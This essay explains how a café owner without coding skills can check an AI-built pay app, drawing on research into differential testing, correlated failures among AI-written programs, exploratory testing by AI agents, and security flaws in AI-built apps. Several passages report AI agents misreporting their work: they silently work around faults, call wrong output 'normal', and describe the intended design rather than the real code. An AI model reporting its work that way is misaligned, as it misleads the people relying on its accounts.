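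Suppose the agent adds a page for sharing out tips. The owner can have the agent run last month's shifts through both the old and new versions of the app. If anyone's wages differ, the update has changed something it shouldn't have. Large companies check their own changes this way. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes its use at Google, where tens of thousands of engineers contribute to the same body of code.

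The two versions share nearly all their code, so they share nearly all their faults. If the late shift paid £24 before the update and pays £24 after it, the results agree and both are wrong. McKeeman warned that knowing a result hasn't changed is useless unless someone knows it was correct. That is a little too strong, since the owner does learn that the new page hasn't changed last month's wages. McKeeman also recommended saving unverified results for later comparison, because if a new version gives a different result, one of them must be wrong.

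She can learn more if she predicts the differences before she looks. After the agent repairs the midnight fault, pay for late shifts should rise and everything else should stay the same. If the pay for an ordinary Tuesday changes as well, the agent has changed something she didn't ask it to.

### When two versions make the same mistake

An owner with no old records could ask another AI agent to build a second app from the same message, run both apps on thousands of invented weeks, and trust the results that match. This works only if the two agents rarely make the same mistake.

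Two versions fail *independently* if learning that one got an input wrong does not change the chance that the other did. Suppose each is wrong on 1% of inputs. If they fail independently, both are wrong on 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and the comparison misses at most one in a hundred of the app's errors. Now suppose that half of each version's errors are shared, meaning that the other version gives the same wrong answer. The versions then agree on a wrong answer for about 0.5% of inputs, and the comparison misses half of the app's errors.

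Builders can share errors without copying from each other. Suppose 2% of inputs are tricky, and two builders who have never met each have an even chance of getting any tricky one wrong. They make no other mistakes, so each version is wrong on 1% of all inputs. But both are wrong on

2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5%,

and if the trap leads everyone who falls into it to the same answer, they will agree.

It is also hard to show by testing that two versions fail independently. To support a claim that both are wrong on at most 1 input in 10,000, the owner would need about 30,000 inputs whose right answers she already knew, and she could use those to test the app directly. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence where software must almost never fail.

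### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers had been relying on that assumption since the late 1970s. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other. The finished system runs all the programs and uses the answer that most of them give. Some supporters also proposed the café owner's plan of running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed.

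Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran each program on a million more inputs and compared its 241 yes-or-no results for each input with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

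The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. To find out whether their failures were independent, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, and calculated how often two or more should fail together by chance:

- The chance that none fails on a given input is *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇).
- The chance that exactly one fails, *P*₁, is the sum of each program's chance of failing while the other 26 succeed.
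- The chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁.

If the 27 programs had failed independently, a million inputs would have produced about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed together.

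Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with the limited precision the program used. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of 180 degrees but forgot an angle of zero. That omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

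Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programmers were students doing a class project, that the program was small, and that the development and testing had been too casual. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had used students too, and that both sides' programs were small by industrial standards. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program still had failures that coincided with those of a program written by a student who had none. As for quality, their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in one of the critics' experiments, although they allowed that that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

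Knight and Leveson's best answer to the critics was a replication by a group led by NASA, which studied 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent. The critics had pointed to their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare, but programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the experiment had tested independence.

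The critics argued that a joint failure misleads a voting system only if the programs produce similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which cannot produce a correct answer has still failed. That is true of a system that has to act, but the critics' objection is stronger for the café owner, who is only looking for errors. If one app shows £24 for a late shift and the other shows £36, the difference alerts her to an error even if both are wrong. The count of joint failures therefore overstates how often a comparison would mislead her, at least for amounts of money. For a yes-or-no output, such as whether a worker may see a page, two wrong answers always agree, so the comparison would miss the error.

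Extra versions reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data. Groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that reliability may be lower than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, never saw two unrelated C compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs arise while the compiler works on its internal version of a program, and those versions differ widely between compilers. Two AI-built pay apps may differ much less, which would make them more likely to share mistakes.

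### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the 1986 specification to agents from five systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of those programs never failed, a better record than the students', but the failures were still far from independent. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

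Using a different company's agent did not reliably prevent shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, and in 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the requirement to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This requirement seems clear enough, though, so the error looks more like a mistake in geometry that the models share.

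Voting reduced failures on average, from 387 in a million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without its failures, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, testing 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest values allowed, 72% did. Five programs voting together raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five came from the same model, the gain was only 24% of what independent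 failures would have brought.

Asking for an unconventional solution made little difference to which inputs the programs failed on, and changing the programming language had only a slightly larger effect. So if the owner wants a second app for comparison, she should get it from a different company's model rather than ask the same agent to do it another way. She might also do better to use the strongest model for the app itself, since no combination of models in the study was more reliable than the strongest one alone.

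It isn't clear whether better models share fewer errors. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, which left out the largest models of the time, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite when models answered questions instead of writing programs. The more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. It also found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, so the owner cannot establish that two models are independent by checking that they come from different companies.

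### How much agreement is worth

Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, put this into a formula. Whenever two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong, so the chance that they disagree cannot be more than the sum of their chances of being wrong. If a model's programs are wrong on a share *E* of inputs and two of them disagree on a share *I*, then

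*I* ≤ 2*E*, or *E* ≥ *I*/2.

If two apps from the same model disagree on 3% of weeks, that model's apps are wrong on at least 1.5% of weeks on average. But if they never disagree, that lower bound is zero, and both could be wrong every week.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models each write ten programs per task for several hundred short tasks. Disagreement among the ten revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model had made errors. On the remaining third, the programs agreed on every input tried, even though some or all were wrong. Using fifty programs instead of ten increased the share of these tasks revealed by only eight percentage points. If a comparison caught two-thirds of defective apps and never rejected a sound one, passing it would lower a 50% chance of a serious defect to 25%.

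The paper also reports that the method never raises a false alarm, but this follows from the assumption that each task has exactly one right answer for every input. The two ways of rounding the café's hours break that assumption.

Agreement among models from different makers is better evidence, though it has the same weakness. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had several such models solve the same problems separately. On 164 programming problems, the models were unanimous on 147, and the result was correct for 95.2% of those. It was correct for 52.9% of the 17 that split them, so a split is a very useful warning. But nearly half of the errors, about seven of fifteen, occurred where all the models agreed.

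Liu calls the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because checking whether answers agree cannot detect such errors. In tests that were not about programming, the floor was zero on two sets of competition mathematics problems and 14.3% on a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, where fewer wrong answers are possible. A week's pay can be almost any amount, so two apps with unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same wrong figure, but two that share a misunderstanding will do so every time.

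### Agreement on the wrong reading

The café does not pay staff for their half-hour lunch break, but the owner forgot to mention this in her request. She asked for boxes in which staff enter their start and finish times, so every builder is likely to make the reasonable assumption that staff are paid for all the time in between. For an eight-hour shift that includes a break, ten apps from ten companies could all show £96 when the correct pay is £90. An eleventh app wouldn't help, because its builder would be working from the same request.

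Comparing the app with her old spreadsheet would reveal this mistake at once, because the spreadsheet leaves out lunch breaks, as she always has. The spreadsheet reflects things she wants but never wrote down, whereas a second app can reflect only the request and its builder's assumptions. If she has both, the spreadsheet is the better comparison for the kinds of shift it covers.

Builders can also make the same mistake in reading a clear request. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which an AI wrote a program and, separately, a rule for checking its output. Both contained the same error, so the wrong program passed. An AI that reviews the builder's work may also miss the errors that the builder missed.

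### Turning a disagreement into a question

A second app is most useful for finding decisions the owner didn't know she had to make. Suppose a worker's shift runs from 22:00 to 02:00 on the October night when the clocks go back. One app subtracts the start time from the end time and calculates £48 for four hours. The other counts the time that actually passed and calculates £60 for five. The owner would probably never have thought of testing this, but once she sees the two figures, she can immediately decide that £60 is right because he worked five hours.

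She could not have settled the disagreement if the agent had asked whether to store times "in local time or UTC", although that may be how the two programs differ. Whoever runs the comparison should reduce each disagreement to one short example, as McKeeman's system did, and show her a shift and the pay each program calculates for it. TiCoder's questions were similar, but they came from short candidate programs rather than finished apps.

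The owner should also be free to answer "neither". If one app calculates £24 for an ordinary late shift because it stops counting at midnight, and the other calculates £36 because it misses an hour elsewhere, both are wrong. She also shouldn't choose a version just because most of the others agree with it. *Semantic Voting*, a 2026 paper on choosing among AI-written programs, notes that a group may contain a correct program that isn't the most common kind. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) found that choosing by consensus often discarded correct solutions to problems that only some of the models could solve. Voting makes sense when nobody knows the answer, but the owner usually knows how long her staff worked and what she promised to pay them.

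## Trying the software through its screens

Most people try out a new app without comparing it with anything. Professional testers do this too, and call it *exploratory testing*. They choose each action based on what the software has just done, rather than following a prepared list of tests. The café owner could spend an evening entering shifts in her pay app, opening every menu and pressing every button. She doesn't need help, and she sees the app as her staff will.

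But if she uses the app for an evening without problems, it may have few faults, or she may have done nothing that would reveal them.

### Four steps to finding a fault

To find a fault through the screens, a tester has to:

1. reach the place where it is,
2. do whatever triggers it,
3. know what should have happened, and
4. notice that something else happened.

The owner reaches the screen for entering shifts within seconds, but she triggers the midnight fault only if she enters a late shift. She will then notice it only if she knows that the shift is worth £48 and looks closely enough to see that the app shows £24. The privacy fault would be obvious without any arithmetic if she saw Anna's wages on Ben's phone, but she never reaches that screen while signed in as the owner.

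Because every step must succeed, the chances multiply:

chance of finding a fault = chance of reaching it × chance of triggering it once there × chance of recognising it once triggered.

Recognising a fault combines the last two steps, and the third step is the oracle problem again. A tester who opens every screen but triggers only a tenth of the faults can find at most a tenth of them, however observant she is.

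*GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which AI agents miss visible faults. An agent trying to complete a task may find a way around a dead button and never mention it, or it may assume that it clicked in the wrong place. People do the same when they press a dead button twice and then use the menu instead. The owner can guard against both mistakes by writing down every time she had to try something again.

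### How many faults AI testers find

Researchers have measured these steps most closely in AI agents, where they can record every click. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 20 web apps that contained 95 known defects. Ten apps were open-source projects, and ten were AI-built imitations of commercial products such as Gmail. Each agent saw only the screen and could take up to 300 actions per app, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. It received no list of things to test and no description of correct behaviour.

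The researchers made the defects in four stages:

1. They collected 3,595 bug fixes from 22 open-source projects. A language model sorted a sample of these into 26 recurring patterns, such as a button that has lost its link to the function it should start.
2. The model introduced one of these patterns into a suitable place in a test app. It also wrote down the correct behaviour, the symptom a user would see, and a series of steps that should make the symptom appear.
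3. Software replayed those steps on a clean copy and a defective copy. The defect stayed in only if another model could see the symptom in the defective copy.
4. Two people independently followed the steps for each of the 103 defects that remained. They agreed on 85% of them, another person settled the rest, and 95 defects passed.

Every defect on the final list was therefore visible to someone who took the right steps in the app. The real café app could have faults that no screen shows, so the results probably overstate how well the agents can judge a whole app.

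| Agent | Defects it reached | Defects it found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 83.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.4% | 25.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.9% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74.7% | 13.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 71.6% | 6.3% |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which has its own planning and memory. The other six models ran in a simple program that the researchers wrote. Small differences in the lower half of the table mean little, since GLM-5.3-Flash scored from 18.9% to 31.6% over four runs.

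Claude Code reached 90 of the 95 defects, triggered 79 of them and recognised 69. The same model in the simpler program triggered 81.2% of the defects it reached, close to Claude Code's 87.8%, but recognised only 61.5% of those it triggered, compared with 87.3% for Claude Code.

Agents sometimes failed to recognise defects that were plainly visible on the screen. One app for converting numbers to Roman numerals turned 421 into CDXX, which is 420. An agent entered 421, saw CDXX and noted that the converter "works normally". In another app, an agent clicked on Alex John's name, landed in a chat with someone called Taylor, and typed a greeting to Taylor. When a window failed to close after an agent had created an item, the agent concluded that the designers must have meant people to create several at once.

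Other defects appeared only after an unusual combination of actions. One app had a *Create* button that stopped working as soon as anyone typed in the search box. An agent that tried the button and the search box separately would have found nothing wrong with either. None of the six simpler agents found any defect of this kind.

Wang and colleagues also separated "near" defects, which show on the screen where the tester triggers them, from "far" defects, which show only somewhere else. In one far defect, a user of an imitation cloud storage service creates a folder and sees the correct name in the list, but the activity log on the home page shows a different name. Claude Code found 65 of the 87 near defects and 4 of the 8 far ones. Eight is too few for a precise comparison, but six of the seven agents found a smaller share of the far defects than of the near ones. In the café, a far defect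 might leave Ben's old hours in the monthly summary after the owner has corrected them on the weekly screen. To find it, she has to make a change and then check every other screen that depends on it.

A defect's depth, meaning the number of actions needed to reach it from the opening page, mattered much less than distance. Claude Code found 73.9% of the defects at least three actions deep and 72.2% of the others.

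Claude Code had found 37.9% of the defects after 100 actions and 72.6% after 300, but another 200 actions added only 3.2 percentage points. Adding more agents did not help much either. The six simpler agents together found 53 defects, fewer than Claude Code found alone, and all seven agents missed the same 18. So an owner who asks several AI agents to explore her app can't assume that one will find what another missed.

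She should also expect false alarms. Claude Code filed 237 reports, about 12 per app, and 31.2% of them matched a planted defect. The researchers examined 20 of the others and found that 11 described real defects that were already in the apps. If that small sample is representative, roughly two-thirds of all the reports were correct.

Suppose the owner investigates every report on her app and finds that none is true. If there was a 50% chance before testing that the app had a serious defect of the kind in the study, using a tester that finds 72.6% of such defects lowers that chance to 22%, while using the weakest tester in the table lowers it only to 48%.

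### Telling the tester what should happen

An AI tester does much better when it is told what the software should do. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent plain-language written requirements for four web apps with 100 planted bugs. The agent found 96% of the bugs, and 96% of its reports were correct. These results are not directly comparable with those from GUITAR-Bench, because the apps and bugs differ and because a written requirement leads the agent to the right place as well as describing the right result.

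In *GUITestScape*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) help to separate those two advantages. They collected 508 defects in 61 Android apps and gave agents tasks that led towards the affected functions, without revealing what correct behaviour would look like. Coding agents such as Claude Code reached about 94% of the defects on average and triggered 86%, but detected only 51%. The best system detected 57%, so knowing where to go evidently wasn't enough. Adding a separate component that only judged whether a response was faulty raised one model from 41% to 71%.

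The owner can supply what these agents lacked by writing "Sign in as Ben and enter a shift from 22:00 to 02:00. The pay should be £48" instead of "test the app". Replit uses a similar form in ViBench, which Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) describes as a public benchmark that scores whether an AI-built app works. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, each ViBench task has a plain-language test plan listing the steps and what must be true after them.

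Some AI app builders include an automatic tester. Replit's September 2025 changelog lists one, App Testing, among the features of its new agent. Replit's documentation describes how the agent opens the finished app in a real browser, clicks through it, enters made-up data where necessary, and then reports and repairs the problems it finds. This suits people who will not test an app themselves. Replit found that its non-technical users thought manual testing was tedious, according to ZenML's summary of a company talk.

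A user can easily believe that App Testing has covered more than it has. The agent runs a test when it judges one worthwhile, not after every change. The feature is off in the free version and works with only some kinds of web app. If the agent cannot get past a sign-in page, it asks the user to take over. If nobody responds within ten minutes, it skips that step, and the test ends if it cannot continue without help. A test left running overnight may therefore never get past the sign-in page.

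Replit saves a video of each session. The owner can watch it without understanding any code and see whether the agent entered a late shift, or ever signed in as anyone but her. The video is better evidence than the agent's summary of its own tests. If the agent missed something important, the owner can follow Replit's advice and name the tasks the agent should test.

### How well people do

GUITAR-Bench reports no score for people, who only checked that its defects were there. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) recounts an old case that is the nearest thing to a test of lay users. A large company had two days to decide whether to accept a web publishing system. It used 14 inexperienced testers, most of them end users, with two days of training in exploratory testing. They reported about 150 defects, or around five per person per day, and the company postponed the release.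 Fixing the 65 most critical defects took three months.

That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many defects the 14 testers missed. The system was also in poor condition, with developers still changing it as it went into production, so faults were easy to find. Three hidden faults in a polished app would be much harder to find.

People also fail to notice faults they have triggered. In an experiment reported in *Efectividad de técnicas de prueba de software* (2015), first-year computing students tested programs by looking at inputs and outputs. On average, their tests exposed 21% of the defects, but the students noticed only 4.2%, about a fifth of those exposed. Earlier experiments with third- and fourth-year students had found detection rates of 51% to 62%. Experience may explain the difference, but the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

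Writing the tests out beforehand does not clearly help. Itkonen and Mäntylä had 51 students test a text editor, repeating an earlier experiment with 79. In both experiments, students who explored freely found about as many defects as those who followed tests they had designed in advance, with less effort and fewer false reports. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, found that free exploration revealed significantly more defects. Both groups had the same total time, so those who prepared tests had less time left for testing. The participants were 24 practitioners and 46 students who had done well in a testing course. All of them knew ways of choosing inputs that a café owner would not, so she probably needs her short list of awkward shifts more than they needed prepared tests.

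She can also ask other people to try the app. Practitioners interviewed for *Exploratory Testing* (2017) stressed the tester's skill, but they also observed that newcomers often find defects that everyone else has overlooked. A waiter who has never seen the app may press things in an order its owner would not think of. The same practitioners warned that defects found this way can be hard to reproduce. Recording the phone's screen mostly solves that problem and shows the agent precisely what went wrong.

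A person and an AI agent may complement each other better than two agents do. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents find with those that human maintainers fix. The agents tended to find logic errors that make software subtly wrong, while the maintainers more often fixed visible failures and software that did not match its description. The study covered code, not screens, so it only indirectly supports having a person and an agent explore the same app.

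### What the screens do not show

Some faults will escape the owner even if she presses every button, because the app looks the same with and without them. The simplest are the unconnected features that Catasta called painted doors. The Replit blog post *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification* (Zhong, Zhao and Carelli, 2025) calls them "Potemkin interfaces". Replit's tester looks for them by running code as well as clicking.

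The owner has a cruder but effective way to check that the app saves shifts. She enters an odd shift, such as 11:07 to 15:22, signs out, and opens the app on a different phone. If the shift is missing, the app didn't really save it. If the shift is there and pays £51, the app must have stored it somewhere both phones can reach. She uses odd times because made-up data is unlikely to include them by chance.

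The app may still save the shift wrongly, for example by filing the hours under the wrong month. This is a far defect, and it would stay hidden for several months, until she opened the annual summary. She can ask for the summary now instead of waiting until she needs it.

Other faults appear only when two people use the app at once. Suppose the owner and Ben both have his week open. She corrects Monday while he adds a shift on Friday. If the app saves the whole week each time, whoever saves last erases the other's change. She can find this fault in a minute with two phones. But if a fault occurs only when two people save within the same hundredth of a second, she could try all evening without triggering it.

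An evening is also too short to test anything that depends on the calendar, such as a new pay week, an employee leaving, or the clocks changing. The agent can make a test copy of the app that lets the owner set the date, so she can work through a year in an hour. This still misses some changes that come with time, such as a hosting company ending a free trial.

An app can also work for one person but fail when many people use it at once. The café owner can easily check this by asking all eight staff to look up their pay at the same moment, which is the heaviest load her app will face. The owner of a public booking site cannot assemble a thousand customers, so she would need an agent or a programmer to simulate them.

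### Signing in as somebody else

Ben opens his pay page and notices that its web address ends in 7. He changes the 7 to an 8 and sees Anna's wages. Security specialists call this *broken access control*, which means the app fails to check whether someone is allowed to see or do what they request.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) measured how common such flaws are. They searched the code-hosting website GitHub for projects made with two popular AI builders, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept 9,041 in which AI had written the first version, at least 90% of the code and at least 90% of the recorded changes. Of these, 984 were web apps that anyone could visit, and the researchers picked 200 of those at random.

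They then looked for flaws in stages. Two AI agents each audited the code of every app twice, with different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. Removing duplicates and flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each one through the code and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live app, which reduced the number to 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers separately examined each remaining flaw and counted the 1,186 that both judged an attacker could exploit.

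The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps, or 91%. They rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. Broken access control affected 64% of the apps. *Injection*, in which an app treats text from outside as instructions, affected 54%, and faulty sign-in or identity checks affected 51.5%.

To check the audit, two outside security researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing its results and found nothing it had missed. The sample includes only open-source projects from two builders, so the café's private app might be more or less likely to be secure. Even so, an owner with no particular reason to think her app is secure should assume it isn't.

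Deng and colleagues worked from the code, and did not measure how many of the flaws a lay user could have found. Their examples suggest that some were within easy reach and others were not:

| Flaw in a real app | Could a lay user have found it? |
|---|---|
| The sign-in page never checked the password | Yes, by typing a wrong one |
| The app put outside text into a page without making it safe | Sometimes, by typing web code into a box |
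| Eleven older functions lacked a check that newer ones had | Probably not, as the screens would look normal |
| An extra way to sign in used a fixed password written in the code | Not unless a screen led to it |
| The code contained a secret key, disguised with a simple cipher | No |
| A backup with users' names and email addresses was in a public code store | Not from any screen of the app |

The first flaw shows why the owner has to misuse the software on purpose. The builder had left a note to add the password check later, and never did. Typing one wrong password would have revealed this immediately, but a year of normal use would not have, because everyone who typed the right password got in, as they should.

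The owner can try a few such things on a test copy with invented staff:

- She opens a worker's pay page as the owner and copies its web address. She signs in as a different worker in another browser and pastes the address there.
- She pastes the same address into a private browser window in which nobody is signed in.
- She tries to sign in with a wrong password, and then as a worker she has just removed.
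- She enters a worker's name as `<b>Ben</b>`, which is web code for bold type. If the name appears in bold, the app is treating what people type as instructions.

Each of these is a severe check for one kind of flaw in one place. An app that refuses to show Ben Anna's pay page may still show him her annual summary. With 20 pages and three kinds of visitor (another worker, a former worker and a stranger), there are 60 combinations to try, which is dull for a person but easy for an agent. Even then, no one can check all of access control from a browser. Deng and colleagues found that 77% of the access-control flaws they studied were in code that runs on the server, and a skilled attacker can send that code requests that no button on the screen would send.

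People can learn to find security flaws. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021) reports that students, most of whom had started with little or no security experience, found a median of 2.47 flaws an hour by free exploration at the end of the course. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 matched pairs of people who looked for security flaws with or without a language model. Those with a model found an average of 9.4 serious flaws, against 4.1 for the others, although the highest scorer worked without one. An agent working alone scored 76, well above the unaided average of about 27. For a café owner who has never studied security, asking such an agent to attack a test copy of her app would probably be more useful than spending another evening testing it herself.

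She can also reduce the number of flaws before she starts looking for them. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which AI had introduced 70 of the flaws and asked an agent for the same features again. With a short, non-expert request, the flaw returned in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be production-ready cut this to 11.0%, while asking the agent to review its changes cut it only to 23.8%. A detailed technical request raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and used less judgement.

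### What an evening of exploring establishes

Trying an app through its screens gives strong evidence that people can do what they need to do with it, but only weak evidence that it never does something wrong. If Ben signs in on his own phone, enters an eight-hour shift and sees £96, that one success shows the app can do this, at least until the next update. But "No worker can see another's pay" is a claim about every page and every way of requesting pay information, so it could still be false even if the app refuses sixty attempts to see a coworker's pay.

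The café's staff probably do fewer than a dozen things with the app, such as entering a shift, correcting one, and looking up this week's pay and perhaps last week's. The owner can have someone try them all in an evening on each kind of phone the staff own. If they all work, the app is usable for most of what happens in an ordinary week, though this doesn't show that it handles late shifts correctly.

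She will also find out whether she asked for the right thing, which no test based on her original message could show. The app has boxes for start and finish times because she requested them. When she watches a waiter try to type 17:45 with wet hands at the end of a shift, she may decide she wants one large button that records the time.

Once the owner has found a problem, the agent can usually fix it. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code the reports of the 69 planted defects it had found, and it repaired 67 of them. In one of the other two cases, the reported defect was a *Reserve* button on a hotel site that did nothing. The agent made the button scroll to the list of rooms, whereas in the original app it opened the payment page. Either behavior would be sensible, so when the owner reports a dead button, she should also mention what she expected it to do.

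## Reading a plain-language account instead of the code

Trying out the app for an evening can't show the owner that it will never reveal one worker's pay to another. The code would show whether it could, but she can't read code. An AI agent could instead write her a list, in plain English, of everything the app does. She would correct anything she didn't intend and approve the rest, and a machine would then check that the code matches the list.

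This division of labour is attractive because only she knows what she wants, and a machine can compare a rule with thousands of lines of code without tiring as a person would. But the plan fails if the list describes the code inaccurately, or if the list is accurate and she doesn't notice that it differs from what she wants.

### Intent formalization

Lahiri's case for this plan, published in March 2026, begins with the "intent gap", the difference between what a user wants a program to do and what it actually does. Programmers have always faced this gap. Lahiri argues that AI makes it worse, because AI produces code faster than people can examine it, and the code looks right even when it is wrong. Lahiri also argues that once people stop reading code, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that it does what they meant. *Intent formalization* automatically translates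 an informal request into specifications that a machine can check.

These specifications range from single examples to complete descriptions:

| Kind of specification | Example for the café | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Four ten-hour days pay £480 | Runs the app on that week |
| Code contract | Pay is between £12 and £18 for each hour worked | Checks the rule whenever the app calculates pay |
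| Logical contract | In every possible week, the first 40 hours earn £12 each and the rest £18 each | Tries to prove the rule without running the app |
| Domain-specific language | All the café's pay rules, in a notation designed for payroll | Generates the code from the rules |

Lahiri does not expect every user to go as far as the bottom row of this table. For a small app, a few tests where the request is ambiguous, like those TiCoder asks users about, may be enough, and people with more at stake can use a fuller specification. Early results are promising for both simpler and more demanding specifications. AI-written contracts caught about one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. For the more demanding kind, a system called 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network formats into specifications and generated provably correct code from them. Most of the evidence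 comes from benchmark problems, though, and Lahiri acknowledges that software that stores data and does several things at once is harder to specify.

The specification may itself be wrong, and Lahiri regards this as the central difficulty. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. The specification required the result to contain only items that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared items.

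The café owner could easily approve a similar rule: "Every shift on a payslip is one the worker entered, and no shift appears twice." But an empty payslip satisfies it. Lahiri describes an automated way to find such gaps by altering a correct result and checking whether the specification rejects the altered version. The owner can do this on paper by crossing out one shift on a correct payslip and looking for a rule on her list that the altered payslip breaks. If she can't find one, the list needs another rule.

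### Whether the account is true of the code

If the owner asks the agent that built the app to describe it, the agent may describe what she asked for instead of what the app does. She would read "Overtime starts after 40 hours in a week" and approve it, even though the app counts overtime by the day.

AI systems have made this mistake in formal descriptions too. In *The proof is in the spec*, an article for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by the leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code they were supposed to describe.

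An account can also be true but too vague to be useful. "The app adds up each worker's hours and applies the overtime rate" could describe either weekly or daily overtime. One remedy is to translate the code into English line by line, using fixed rules that leave no room for summarising. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, did this with programs by two AI models and collected about 200 bugs from each. Two experienced programmers judged that a reader could recognise 82% of one model's bugs and 83% of the other's from the English version. The rest mostly depended on details of the programming language, such as how a ready-made function behaves.

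So even this careful translation left nearly a fifth of the bugs hidden. If an account reveals 82% of serious defects and the owner notices half of those, she catches 41%. Finding nothing wrong would then lower the chance of a serious defect from 50% to 37%.

### Whether the reader notices

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) studied readers' judgement separately from the accuracy of the explanations they read. They had an AI analyse 27 weeks of marketing data for an imaginary television company and explain its methods and results in English. They then checked the explanations against the code by hand and corrected any errors, so if readers missed a flaw in the analysis, an inaccurate explanation was not the cause.

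The first ten readers worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses. Every analysis came with a highlighted note saying that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. The readers had to restate the AI's method in their own words. They were paid $8 each, and the three best reviewers would earn a $6 bonus.

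These readers found many real flaws, including technical ones, but caught none reliably. Nobody objected when the AI looked for the best marketing plan only within the limits of past spending, although a company can spend more than it has before. Nobody named the factors the AI should have added to a model for predicting sales. Most readers also accepted an explanation of sudden sales peaks that ignored seasonal effects such as holidays, which people in marketing know well.

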